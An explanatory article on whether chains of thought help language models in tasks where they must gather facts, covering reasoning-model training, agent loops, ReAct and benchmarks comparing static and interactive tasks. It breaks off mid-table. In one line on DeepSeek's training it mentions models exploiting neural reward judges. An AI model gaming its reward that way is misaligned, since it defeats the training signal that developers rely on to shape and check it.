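# Whether reasoning helps language models act well when they must gather information

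## Reasoning models, agents and tasks where the facts must be found

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer or action. This intermediate text includes trial calculations, checks and failed attempts. Reasoning models do very well on competition mathematics, examination questions and other problems that state every fact. But a doctor, a repair technician or a programmer hunting a bug starts with too little information and has to get more by asking, testing and looking. Results on fully stated problems don't show how much a long chain of thought helps with that kind of work.

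A task is static if the prompt contains everything needed to solve it, and interactive if some of the needed information appears only in response to what the agent does. For example, suppose a garden pump will not run because exactly one of four parts has failed. Current passes through these parts in order: a circuit breaker, a float switch, a buried cable and the pump's motor. The voltage is 230 volts after the breaker, 230 after the switch and zero at the motor's terminals, so the cable is broken. When the prompt includes all three readings, the task is static and the model only needs to reason correctly. The task becomes interactive if the model is told only that the pump is dead and must take an action to get each reading.

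### What training on checkable answers did

Ordinary language models can also write out their working. By 2022 researchers knew that giving a model a few worked examples, or just telling it to think step by step, made it write intermediate steps and improved its answers. In 2024 developers began training models to do this on a large scale. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company had trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat what was rewarded most. The first improvement was large. On the 2024 AIME, an examination for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Newer models have since replaced both.

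That announcement described the training only in outline. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe a few months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model under training writes 16 attempts, and a program checks them, by comparing the final answer with the known one in mathematics or by running test cases in programming. A correct attempt earns a reward, and so does keeping to the required layout. Nothing grades the reasoning itself. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then scores each attempt against the others in its group:

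$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its "advantage". If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and we ignore the layout reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no training signal, so the method depends on questions that the model solves only some of the time.

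DeepSeek applied this to a base model without first showing it any human-written reasoning. The model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer during training as it checked its work more and tried more alternative approaches, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Some of that growth came from a higher length limit. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum late in training, length and accuracy both jumped.

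The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this family of methods by its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and contrasts it with the older practice of training on human ratings. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), automatic checking is one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models. A checker takes little compute and is hard to exploit. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge answers to reasoning problems, because models in large training runs find ways to exploit such judges.

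This kind of training rewards correct deduction but not gathering information. If a model trains on a thousand pump cases with all the readings supplied, for example, it can't be rewarded for asking for a missing one. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the resulting model could not use tools such as search engines and improved little on its predecessor in software engineering, where slow evaluation had kept DeepSeek from doing much reinforcement learning. DeepSeek expected later versions to fix both problems. These weaknesses reflected gaps in the model's training and do not establish a limit on what reasoning can do.

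Test-time compute is the computation used when a model runs, rather than when it is trained. o1's accuracy rose smoothly with both training and test-time compute. A model can use more test-time compute by writing a longer chain of thought or by making repeated attempts. o1 scored 74% with single attempts, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. Many current models also have a reasoning effort setting, which influences how much they reason before responding. OpenAI's developer documentation lists levels from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. A model at a given level still writes less on easy tasks, and the total can range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

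All of this computation uses only the facts the model already has. If the four pump faults are equally likely and nobody has measured anything, a majority vote among 64 diagnoses is right one time in four, and a vote among 64,000 is no more accurate.

### The same pump with nothing measured

A chess player sees the whole position. A card player does not see the other hands and has to infer them from how people play. Situations of the second sort are partially observable: there is a true state of affairs, the player cannot see it, and what the player does see depends on it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from operations research to the problem of choosing the best actions under such conditions. The central object in this theory is the belief, a probability for each state the world might be in.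 While the hidden state stays fixed, as the pump's fault does, Bayes' rule updates the belief after each action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s) = \frac{P(o \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s', a)\, b(s')}$$

Each fault's new probability is its old probability multiplied by how likely the reading would be with that fault, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

Before the model can update, though, it has to notice that information is missing. "My pump is dead, what is wrong with it?" looks answerable as it stands, and a language model can immediately produce a fluent diagnosis.

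The agent must then choose what to check, and the best first check depends on its beliefs about the likely fault as well as on the wiring. The standard measure of a reading's value is its information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty in bits. If each fault has probability 1/4, the voltage after the float switch is a good first reading because it splits the possible faults in half. A reading of 230 volts rules out the breaker and the switch, leaving the cable and the motor at 1/2 each, and a second reading at the motor's terminals identifies the fault. This plan always takes two readings, while working outwards from the breaker takes 2.25 on average. But if breakers cause 70% of such failures and the other parts 10% each, starting at the breaker takes only 1.5 readings on average, while halving the circuit still takes two.

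The agent also has to decide when to stop taking readings. Suppose the first reading has narrowed the fault to the cable or the motor, both equally likely, and replacing the wrong part wastes £60. Guessing now would waste £30 on average, so a second reading that settles the question is worth taking if it costs £5 of labour, but not if it costs £40.

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turned the same structure into a general test format. Each case has a hidden answer, each query uses a known amount of a limited budget, and the score is the probability that the final answer is right. In one task, the model reads a short, seemingly contradictory story and must work out the hidden explanation within 20 rounds. A judge replies to each question with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". Proposing an explanation also uses up a round, but a wrong proposal does not end the game.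 Yue, Zhu and colleagues argue that tests with a fixed input leave too little room for a model to decide what evidence to seek. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change in ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests with unfamiliar rules, which has moved from static grids to interactive environments.

### The agent loop

A model needs some connection to the pump to take a reading. An agent is a model run in a loop, where it observes, acts and observes the result. Its environment is whatever it acts on and gets feedback from, such as a website, a code base, a game or a person. The loop comes from reinforcement learning, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out, and language models fit into it with little change.

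*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works through a request. Software assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. The software carries out any tool request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which may be a question.

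For the pump, the first observation is the complaint. The model lists four suspects in its reasoning and selects a reading that would rule some of them out. Its action is a request for the voltage after the float switch. The software passes the request to a meter or a technician and appends the new observation, "230 volts", to the prompt. On the second pass, the model reasons from the longer prompt, where the belief should now be narrowed to the cable and the motor, and outputs a request for the voltage at the motor's terminals. The third pass ends with a diagnosis.

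No step in this loop stores the belief as a table of probabilities, so unless the model writes the belief down, it has to work it out again on each pass from whatever text the surrounding software supplies. The prompt grows with every action, but a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. If the line "230 volts after the switch" is lost, the agent may well measure the voltage again.

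The harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what stays in the model's memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent measures the harness and the model together. Two published scores for the same model can therefore differ because of the harness alone.

### ReAct

The practice of alternating reasoning with action in language models goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Until then, researchers had mostly studied the two separately, having models either reason at length with no access to the world or act with little or no written reasoning. *ReAct* treats a piece of free text, called a "thought", as another kind of action. A thought changes the context, which is the text the model reads when it produces its next step, but it does not affect the environment or return an observation.

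They tried this by giving PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, a few worked examples in its prompt. Two of the tests were question answering and fact checking with a simple Wikipedia search tool. The other two were a text game set in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop).

| Success rate (%) | Reasoning only | Acting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (HotpotQA) | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
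| Fact checking (Fever) | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| Household game, best of six prompts | – | 45 | 71 |
| Online shop | – | 30.1 | 40.0 |

The agent acted better with thoughts than without them in all four tests, and the gain was largest in the household game. Without thoughts, it lost track of where things were, and in one attempt it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink where there wasn't one. The kind of thought also mattered, as success in the household game fell from 71% to 53% when the examples limited thoughts to the current state and what remained to be done.

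On question answering, however, reasoning alone did slightly better than reasoning combined with search. Yao and colleagues read 200 transcripts to see why. Invented facts caused 56% of the reasoning-only model's failures and none of the combined method's failures in the sample. But reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and search, caused 47% of the combined method's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone. Another 23% of the combined method's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful.

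Their best fact-checking score, 64.6%, came from a crude rule for noticing missing information. The model answered from memory 21 times and searched only if no answer came up in at least half of the attempts.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and reports that changes as small as swapping in synonyms make the method work less well. If that is right, the 2022 scores are weak evidence that interleaved reasoning improves decisions. The objection concerns models that imitate examples in a prompt, and it does not settle what happens when models learn to reason through training. The format is still in use; OpenAI describes its reasoning models as able to think between tool calls.

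### Three questions

"Does reasoning help agents?" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together.

Running the same agent on the same interactive tasks at low and high reasoning effort shows whether more reasoning raises its score. A higher score is valuable, but it does not show that the agent gathers information better. The agent may gather the same information and draw better conclusions from it.

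A matched comparison measures how much worse a model does when it must gather the facts than when they are supplied. The same model diagnoses the same pumps twice, once with the three readings in the prompt and once when it must request them. A model that knows nothing about circuits will do badly both times, so its ignorance won't be mistaken for a failure to investigate. The comparison must also account for how many readings the model may request. With four equally likely faults and only one reading allowed, no model can be right more than half the time, so one that scores 100% with all the readings supplied and 50% when it must request them is already doing as well as possible.

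To check whether an agent's actions follow from its written reasoning, one can compare each action in the transcript with the text before it. If the agent writes that it should test the motor's terminals and then orders a new motor, it shows a knowing-doing gap, whatever its final score. Outsiders cannot always make this check, because some developers, including OpenAI, do not return the raw reasoning text. Whether the agent succeeded must be checked outside the transcript. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

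A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a model might correctly diagnose 96 of 100 pumps when given full readings, but only 45 at low effort and 65 at high effort when it must ask for them. More reasoning helps this model, but it still diagnoses 31 fewer pumps than it does with full readings, and every action may match the reasoning before it. A second model might diagnose 50 in all three conditions. Having to ask for readings doesn't lower its score, but it diagnoses poorly even when given all of them. A third might name the right reading to take in every case, then order a new motor without taking it.

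## How much performance drops when a model must find the facts itself

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on two sets of office tasks. In the first set, the prompt contained a complete file and a proposed action, such as a refund, and the model only had to judge whether to allow it. It scored 98%. In the second set, the model had to look up the records and issue the refund itself, and it scored 32%. Having to look up the records may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets contained different cases and those in the second set may have been harder.

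Scores from unrelated benchmarks are even harder to compare. If a model gets 95% on competition mathematics and 40% on a web-browsing test, it may be bad at finding facts or at reading web pages, it may have trained on far more mathematics, or the browsing test may give no credit for nearly correct answers. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

A matched comparison, like the one with the pumps, removes most other explanations for a gap in performance by keeping the model and the cases the same. Ideally, the only difference is whether the facts are supplied. In practice, researchers often also change the number of steps, the tools or even the question, so a gap is hard to interpret without knowing what else differed.

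### A planner that has to ask

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, made this comparison on 43 planning tasks, such as routing delivery vans and rostering nurses. The model receives a short request and the organisation's records. An "operator" knows several facts that the records omit or get wrong, such as a truck breakdown that morning or a nurse's lapsed certificate. In the main experiment, a language model plays the operator, and its style of reply is based on 79 sessions in which people played the role.

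The tested model can question the operator, run optimisation software and submit a plan. The model is told that its first plan will count, so it has good reason to ask questions before submitting one. The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about a specific object, so a general question such as "any other constraints?" yields no information.

In one task, the model must plan a morning of door-to-door rides with two vehicles, keeping the total distance as short as possible. The records say vehicle 1 has until 11:40 to return to the depot, but the operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00. If the model doesn't ask the operator when vehicle 1 has to be back, it could plan a route that ends at 11:15, which fits everything it has read but won't work.

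A program scores each plan $x$ under the true conditions:

$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the plan is unworkable} \\ \min\left\{1,\ \dfrac{f(x)-z}{|z|}\right\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the quantity to minimize, in this case the plan's distance, and $z$ is its lowest value among workable plans. If the best workable plan covers 40 km, a workable plan of 46 km has a loss of 0.15. The route that ends at 11:15 has a loss of 1, however short it is.

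Optimisation software can also calculate how much it matters whether the model knows a particular fact $h$. Tang and colleagues use minimax regret, which is the loss of the safest plan open to someone who does not know whether $h$ holds:

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x \mid h \text{ does not hold}),\ \ell(x \mid h \text{ holds})\}$$

For the 10:00 return, the safest plan is the shortest one that gets vehicle 1 back by 10:00, since it works under either deadline. If the model knows none of the other hidden facts, that plan is 35.3% longer than the best plan under the later deadline, a regret of 0.353. If it knows all of them, the regret falls to 0.007. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the regret instead rises from zero when the model knows none of the other facts to 0.141 when it knows them all. Which facts are worth asking about therefore depends on the answers so far.

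Ignoring a fact can be risky even when the regret is small, because the formula gives the regret for a model that hedges. A model that treats the 11:40 deadline as certain can still produce an unworkable plan and lose everything.

The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. This deadline doesn't change which plan is best, though it sounds as important as the deadline for vehicle 1. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin, and they included 95 twins to check whether models can tell which facts matter.

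Each model also did every task with all the hidden facts in its prompt and no operator. The asking gap is the first plan's loss when the model has to ask for the facts, minus its loss when the prompt contains them all.

| Model | Loss with all facts | Loss when it must ask | Asking gap | Unworkable first plans | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 58% | 8.2 |
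| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 79% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 81% | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 98% | 0.6 |

Nearly all of the loss came from unworkable plans. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models, submitted unworkable plans in 25 of 43 tasks, which account for 0.58 of its loss of 0.60. Its other 18 plans were on average only about 5% worse than the best possible. The model optimised well, but often for conditions that no longer held. The size of the gap depends on counting every unworkable plan as a total loss, whereas a real dispatcher who notices at 9:30 that vehicle 1 is running late can often rescue part of the morning.

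A weak planner can also have a small asking gap, because its loss is already high with all the facts and cannot exceed 1. This partly explains why DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which loses 0.26 with all the facts, has the smallest gap in the table. On the 17 tasks that make up most of the large problems, its loss rose from 0.59 to 1.0, so the gap could not have been larger.

A better questioner could have avoided most of the loss on smaller tasks. A script that asked the simulated operator about every hidden fact in turn reached the best plan on 21 of 22 tasks, although it knew in advance which facts existed. Part of the gap on the large tasks may be unavoidable. They involve many flights, vessels or clients, and the operator asks for a narrower question when one covers more than three objects, so even an excellent questioner might miss something in 15 messages. GPT-6.1 Sol's gap was 0.81 on the large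 tasks, but it was also 0.18 on the eight easiest tasks, where the records list six or seven candidate plans and the model made no errors when it had the facts.

After a rejection, a model could revise its plan up to twice, which cut the losses to between 0.42 and 0.62. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing, improved from 0.98 to 0.62. The model learns from a rejection that something is wrong and often which part, so the final plan is a poor measure of how well the model asked questions. Simulated operators are usually more helpful at this stage than real ones. After a wrong plan, people left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, while a language model with a simple operator prompt did so in 7%.

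### Searching without knowing what to look for

If the models knew which facts could change a plan, they would learn those facts much more often than the twins, but their preference was weak. Before its first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol had learned 52% of the facts that mattered and 41% of the twins. On the main group of large tasks, it asked more questions, about 11 per task, but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins. Measuring information gain in bits would not detect this failure, because an answer about a twin also removes uncertainty, even though that uncertainty has no bearing on the plan.

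An earlier experiment shows the same difficulty with a search engine instead of an operator. In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) took arithmetic word problems written for schoolchildren and separated each question from its premises. They turned every premise into a short document, such as a receipt or an inventory log, and put all 32,315 documents into one database. The model sees only the question but can search the database. Each search returns five documents, and the model can page through more.

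One question was "How much more did Kelly pay than Becky in May 1990?" The question doesn't mention apples, but answering it requires six documents about them, including price labels, an order slip and two discount records. OpenAI's o3 tried queries about ledgers, an electricity bill, lunch payments and membership dues. A query using the keyword "ledger" had not returned Becky's discount record, but o3 found it on its fifth search, when it searched the financial records again with simpler wording.

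GPT-5 answered 67% of the questions correctly, about 33 percentage points below its score with the documents in the prompt. It found every relevant document in only 52% of the tasks, so it must have answered some questions correctly without all the evidence. o3 scored 68%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38% and GPT-4o 23%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their scores are now out of date. Zhu and colleagues kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve with all the documents supplied, which makes the static version somewhat easier than ordinary school arithmetic.

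To study how the models searched, researchers sorted the documents into 250 groups by topic and matched each search to the nearest group. The models seldom returned to a topic after leaving it. Such returns made up 25% of o3's search steps, 17% of GPT-5's, 7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and under 1% of GPT-4o's. Models that returned more often also answered more questions correctly.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure partly reflects whether a model searched at all. Returning to a topic takes at least three searches, and GPT-4o averaged fewer than two per task. Zhu and colleagues also gave four models an extra tool that was labelled for revisiting earlier queries but worked exactly like the ordinary search. With it, Qwen3-235B rose from 19% to 46%, Kimi K2 rose from 37% to 46%, Llama-4-Scout gained three points, and Llama-4-Maverick fell from 20% to 11%. But a tool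 labelled for exploring new queries also raised Qwen3-235B to 42%. Each tool increased its average from about one search per task to about four, which may explain most of its gain.

### What else changes along with the facts

Besides finding the facts, an agent in an interactive task has to format its tool calls correctly, keep track of a longer history and get more steps right. Trouble with any of these can lower its score.

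The tool format alone can cause a huge drop in performance. In GSM-Agent, DeepSeek-R1 averaged zero searches and scored under 1%. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to the model expecting a different tool-call format, and excluded the model from their main results. Its score would have made a model that can surely do school arithmetic look completely unable to investigate.

They also varied the size of the database while keeping the tools and the kind of question the same. When the database held a sixteenth of the problems and their documents, o3's score rose from 68% to 80%, Grok-4's from 53% to 69% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 38% to 62%. The smaller databases came with fewer questions, so the scores don't cover exactly the same cases. Still, easier document searches can explain a rise of this size, unlike tool formats or arithmetic.

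Extra steps matter most in *InteractiveWorld*, a simulator from Meta. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used it to test models as assistants that see through a person's smart glasses and give spoken guidance. Another model plays the person in a simulated home or workplace, and the assistant passes a task only if every required object ends up in the right place and state. They also made a static version of the same 120 tasks by stopping each recording just before the assistant had to respond and asking one question about it.

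| Type of task | Claude Fable 5.1, static (%) | Claude Fable 5.1, interactive (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, static (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, interactive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a procedure | 45 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| Planning | 65 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Helping a blind user | 65 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Making a decision | 70 | 85 | 70 | 70 |
| Preventing a mistake | 75 | 50 | 75 | 15 |
| Finding an object | 50 | 40 | 50 | 25 |

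Averaged over the six types of task, Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62% on static questions to 42% when it had to find the facts itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 58% to 31%. But the static questions require much less. In one guidance task, the assistant must help someone prepare an area for visitors, while the static version requires only the first step (close the open staff locker). An assistant that gets each instruction right 95% of the time would pass 95% of such questions but only 60% of tasks that need ten instructions in a row. Length seems to matter here, since success within each type of task fell by about 43 points from the shortest tasks to the longest.

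The static question can also give away part of the answer. In one prevention task, a person says that some dough is ready and will go straight into the oven. The dough needs an X cut into the top first, so the assistant should interrupt. The static version includes the question of whether to interrupt, but a live assistant has to notice without a prompt that this is the moment to speak.

Claude Fable 5.1 did better on decisions when working interactively than when answering static questions, by three tasks out of 20. A plausible explanation for this small difference is that Wang and colleagues counted static questions without enough evidence as failures, while a live assistant can ask for a better view. They saw models ask the person to look around a room or turn a package over to show its label. Overall, these results show that helping someone through a whole task is harder than answering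 one question about it, but not how much of the drop comes from missing facts.

The office tasks raise a different problem because judging a proposed action is easier than working out what to do. Lin and colleagues reran 100 of their single-action cases in both forms. In the static form, the agent received all the evidence and judged whether to permit a proposed action. In the interactive form, it had to look up the evidence, work out the action and carry it out. Using the same cases in both forms did not shrink the gap. GLM-5.2, run in the GLM family's own harness, ZCode, scored 99% in the static form and 33% in the interactive one.

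The proposed action was correct in all 100 static cases, so an agent that always answered "allow" would have scored 100%. In a separate check, the agents rejected all 24 faulty actions, so they were not doing this. Lin and colleagues also built a fairer control with 99 scenarios from 33 of the tasks. The proposed action is correct in a third of the scenarios and has one wrong detail in another third. In the rest, a decisive record is missing, so the agent should hold off. Each scenario has a static form, where the agent gets the proposed action and the relevant records, and an interactive form, where it gets the same action but must retrieve the records itself.

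| Model and harness | Static, 100 cases (%) | Interactive, 100 cases (%) | Gap (points) | Gap in the balanced control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 95 | 52 | 43 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 97 | 28 | 69 | −10 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 99 | 33 | 66 | 13 |

In this control, six of the eight combinations of model and harness with usable results had a gap between 5 and 13 points. The gap was 5 points for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their makers' own harnesses. The other two combinations had many badly formatted answers, which can evidently enlarge or reverse a gap. In the shared Inspect harness, GLM-5.2 did better interactively, but 23 of its 99 static answers were invalid, compared with one of its interactive answers. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 22 points in the same harness, where 24 of its interactive answers and five of its static answers were invalid.

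Lin and colleagues suggest that the gaps shrank because the agents no longer had to construct the action. I would put more weight on two other changes, although the experiment cannot separate them. First, the control is scored only on the verdict, whereas an interactive run on the original cases succeeds only if the agent collects every required piece of evidence before it acts. A typical case needs about six lookups, and an agent that issues the right refund after four of them fails. Second, a proposed refund names the customer's charge and the amount, which tells the agent what to check.

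Their records of the full set of single-action tasks fit this reading. In 37% to 67% of the runs where the agent acted, it did so before it had all the required evidence. When agents gathered all the evidence first, they succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness. Constructing the action was therefore rarely the obstacle, at least when the agent had investigated fully, though those cases may have been easier.

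Agents also sometimes acted without the evidence they needed, even after looking in the right place. When Lin and colleagues removed one decisive record from each of 43 cases, three agents acted less often but still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had used the tool that should have returned the record, though it may not have noticed that the record was missing.

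*From Questions to Decisions* has the best control for the extra demands of interaction. Its main comparison uses the same records, optimisation software, answer format and scoring in both conditions, but the version with all the facts has no operator. Tang and colleagues therefore also ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the 24 smaller tasks with an operator in both conditions. When the operator stated every hidden fact in its first message, only one or two of the model's 24 first plans were unworkable, depending on which simulated operator was used, compared with 14 or 16 when the model had to ask.

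The control is not perfect. The operator's instructions still described the facts as private after the operator had revealed them, and Tang and colleagues ran a single model once per task. They also told the model that it had three attempts when it was given all the facts, but that only its first plan counted when it had to ask for them. If that difference had any effect, it should have made the model more careful when it had to ask, which would have narrowed the gap. Tests with human operators also showed a gap, with 33% of first plans unworkable when the model had to ask and 6% when it had all the facts.

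Models perform worse when they must find the facts themselves, but the size of the drop varies a great deal with how much the prompt reveals about where to look. A model does only slightly worse when it already has a proposed refund to check and must retrieve the records itself, but it usually fails when it must discover, without any hint of a change, that vehicle 1's deadline has changed.

### When searching beats a supplied reading list

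Models can also score higher when they find the information themselves. *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng et al., 2026) asks models to propose a research hypothesis in each of 40 narrow scientific subfields. In the static version, the model reads the titles and abstracts of a fixed set of papers. In the active version, it gets only the name of the subfield and can call a literature search tool up to ten times. In both versions, the model writes its proposal as a single paragraph of 80 to 150 words. Three language models then rate the proposal from 1 to 10 on originality, feasibility, clarity, impact and specificity, with originality counting most. Two of these raters, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, were also tested, so they helped rate their own proposals.

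Of the 28 models in the main analysis, 19 scored higher when they did their own searching, and the average gain was 0.34 points. Stronger models gained more. The quarter of models with the best static scores gained 0.76 points, while the weakest quarter lost 0.18. GLM-5.1 rose from 5.13 to 6.33, and Gemma-2 27B fell from 4.02 to 3.20. The correlation between a model's static score and its gain was 0.69. The pattern held when Mo and colleagues measured static scores and gains on separate halves of the subfields, and when they left out models' ratings of their own work.

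This result is consistent with the drops on other tasks, because the static prompt here leaves out some of what the model needs. An arithmetic problem has a fixed set of premises, and a model that has them all cannot gain by searching for more. A reading list for a research idea is never complete in that way. The list in this experiment helped little, since models that received no papers and worked from memory scored about as well as models that received it.

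The papers that the agents found were not much better than those on the original reading list. When Mo and colleagues gave each model the papers from its own earlier search in a single static prompt, its score rose by only 0.08, which could easily be chance. The other 0.26 points of the gain appeared only when the model did the search itself. It could then choose its next query based on what it had just read, but it also had more turns to work on the idea, and the experiment does not separate these benefits.

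Ratings improved for feasibility, clarity and specificity, but did not change significantly for originality. Language models gave all the ratings, so it is unclear whether scientists would prefer the ideas that came from active search. Mo and colleagues say a study with expert raters is the most important check they have not yet done.

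## Choosing informative questions and experiments

An agent that must find the facts itself has to decide what to ask. It can score each possible question before hearing the reply by using entropy to calculate the question's information gain.

### Sixteen possible answers

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief. If the belief gives each possible state $s$ a probability $b(s)$, its entropy in bits is

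$$H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\,\log_2 b(s)$$

For $N$ equally likely states this comes to $\log_2 N$, so 16 equally likely answers have an entropy of 4 bits. Certainty has an entropy of zero. The expected information gain of an action $a$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

$$\text{EIG}(a) = H(b) - \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, H(b_{a,o})$$

Here $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after taking action $a$ and observing $o$.

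Suppose the hidden answer is a whole number from 1 to 16. "Is it greater than 8?" leaves eight numbers whatever the reply, which is 3 bits of entropy, so the question gains 1 bit. "Is it 11?" gains all 4 bits if the reply is yes, but that happens only once in 16 times. A no leaves 15 numbers and gains just 0.09 bits. On average the guess is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{16}\times 4 + \tfrac{15}{16}\times 0.093 \approx 0.34 \text{ bits}$$

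Four halving questions are always enough to find the number, while guessing one number at a time takes about 8.4 questions on average and 15 at worst. The difference grows quickly with the number of possibilities. For a million numbers, 20 halving questions are enough, while guessing takes about half a million on average.

No yes/no question can gain more than 1 bit on average. If the hidden state fully determines the reply, the gain depends only on the probability $q$ of a yes:

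$$-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

This is largest when $q$ is one half. It also explains why the best first reading on the pump depended on how often breakers fail. When breakers cause 70% of failures and the other parts 10% each, a reading at the breaker gains 0.88 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for a reading after the float switch.

A question is less informative if the reply is partly random, even when yes and no are equally likely. A coin toss has two equally likely outcomes but reveals nothing about the hidden number. In guessing games about animals, "Is it cute?" has some of the same weakness, because even someone who knows the animal could answer either way.

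### When the most informative question is the wrong one

A greedy agent always takes the action with the largest immediate information gain. This strategy can go wrong when some of the uncertainty is irrelevant to the decision, as with the twins in the planning tasks.

Suppose the 16 answers are diseases, and 15 of them have the same treatment. Asking whether the patient has the one exception gains only 0.34 bits about the disease, but it settles the treatment. A question that splits the diseases into two groups of eight gains one bit about the disease but leaves the treatment uncertain half the time. The solution is to measure entropy over the decision, which here is the choice of treatment. That choice has only 0.34 bits of uncertainty. The question about the exception removes all of it, while the question that splits the diseases in half removes about 0.07 bits.

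Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, define relevance precisely in a different way, using minimal sufficient sets. A minimal sufficient set is a smallest group of unknown facts that determines the answer, whatever those facts turn out to be. For example, if an animal that can swim must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, one such set for identifying it is whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

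One study tested models, including GPT-5, on logic puzzles with some facts removed. The models almost never mistook an incomplete puzzle for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, no model picked exactly the right pair in more than 40% of puzzles, and when three were missing, no model picked the right set in more than 20%. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly. They solved the puzzles correctly when given the values of the missing facts, so their difficulty was in working out which facts to ask for.

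Greedy choice can also fail when an action is useful only in combination with a later one. Suppose a pump has one of two equally likely faults, and its controller has a warning light. On older controllers, red means the first fault and green means the second. On newer ones the colours are swapped, and the technician thinks either version equally likely. Checking the light or the version number alone provides no information about the fault, but checking both identifies it. A greedy agent therefore assigns no value to either check, and will prefer any other that provides even a hundredth of a bit of information about the fault.

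Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, built a task in which the first useful question reveals context but nothing about the patient's disease. A model trained to consider the value of the next two questions learned to ask for the context first, and it identified diseases much more often than a model trained to consider only the next question. Looking ahead made a smaller difference in Twenty Questions, so immediate information gain is a fair measure of a question's value in ordinary guessing games.

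### Switching reasoning on in a guessing game

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, used this measure to compare models with and without a chain of thought. In their game, Guess My City, the hidden city is one of the world's 40 most populous. The tested model asks yes/no questions for up to 30 turns and wins by naming the city. A second model is given the city and answers the questions, and a third removes the cities that each answer rules out. The information gained in a turn is the fall in $\log_2$ of the number of cities left, so a game can yield at most $\log_2 40$, or 5.32 bits. Each model played 120 games, three for each city.

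In the fully observable version, the model receives the list of remaining cities before every question. In the partially observable version, it receives only the conversation so far and must infer which cities are still possible without having been given the original 40.

| Model | List of cities | Chain of thought | Games won (%) | Average turns | Bits per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
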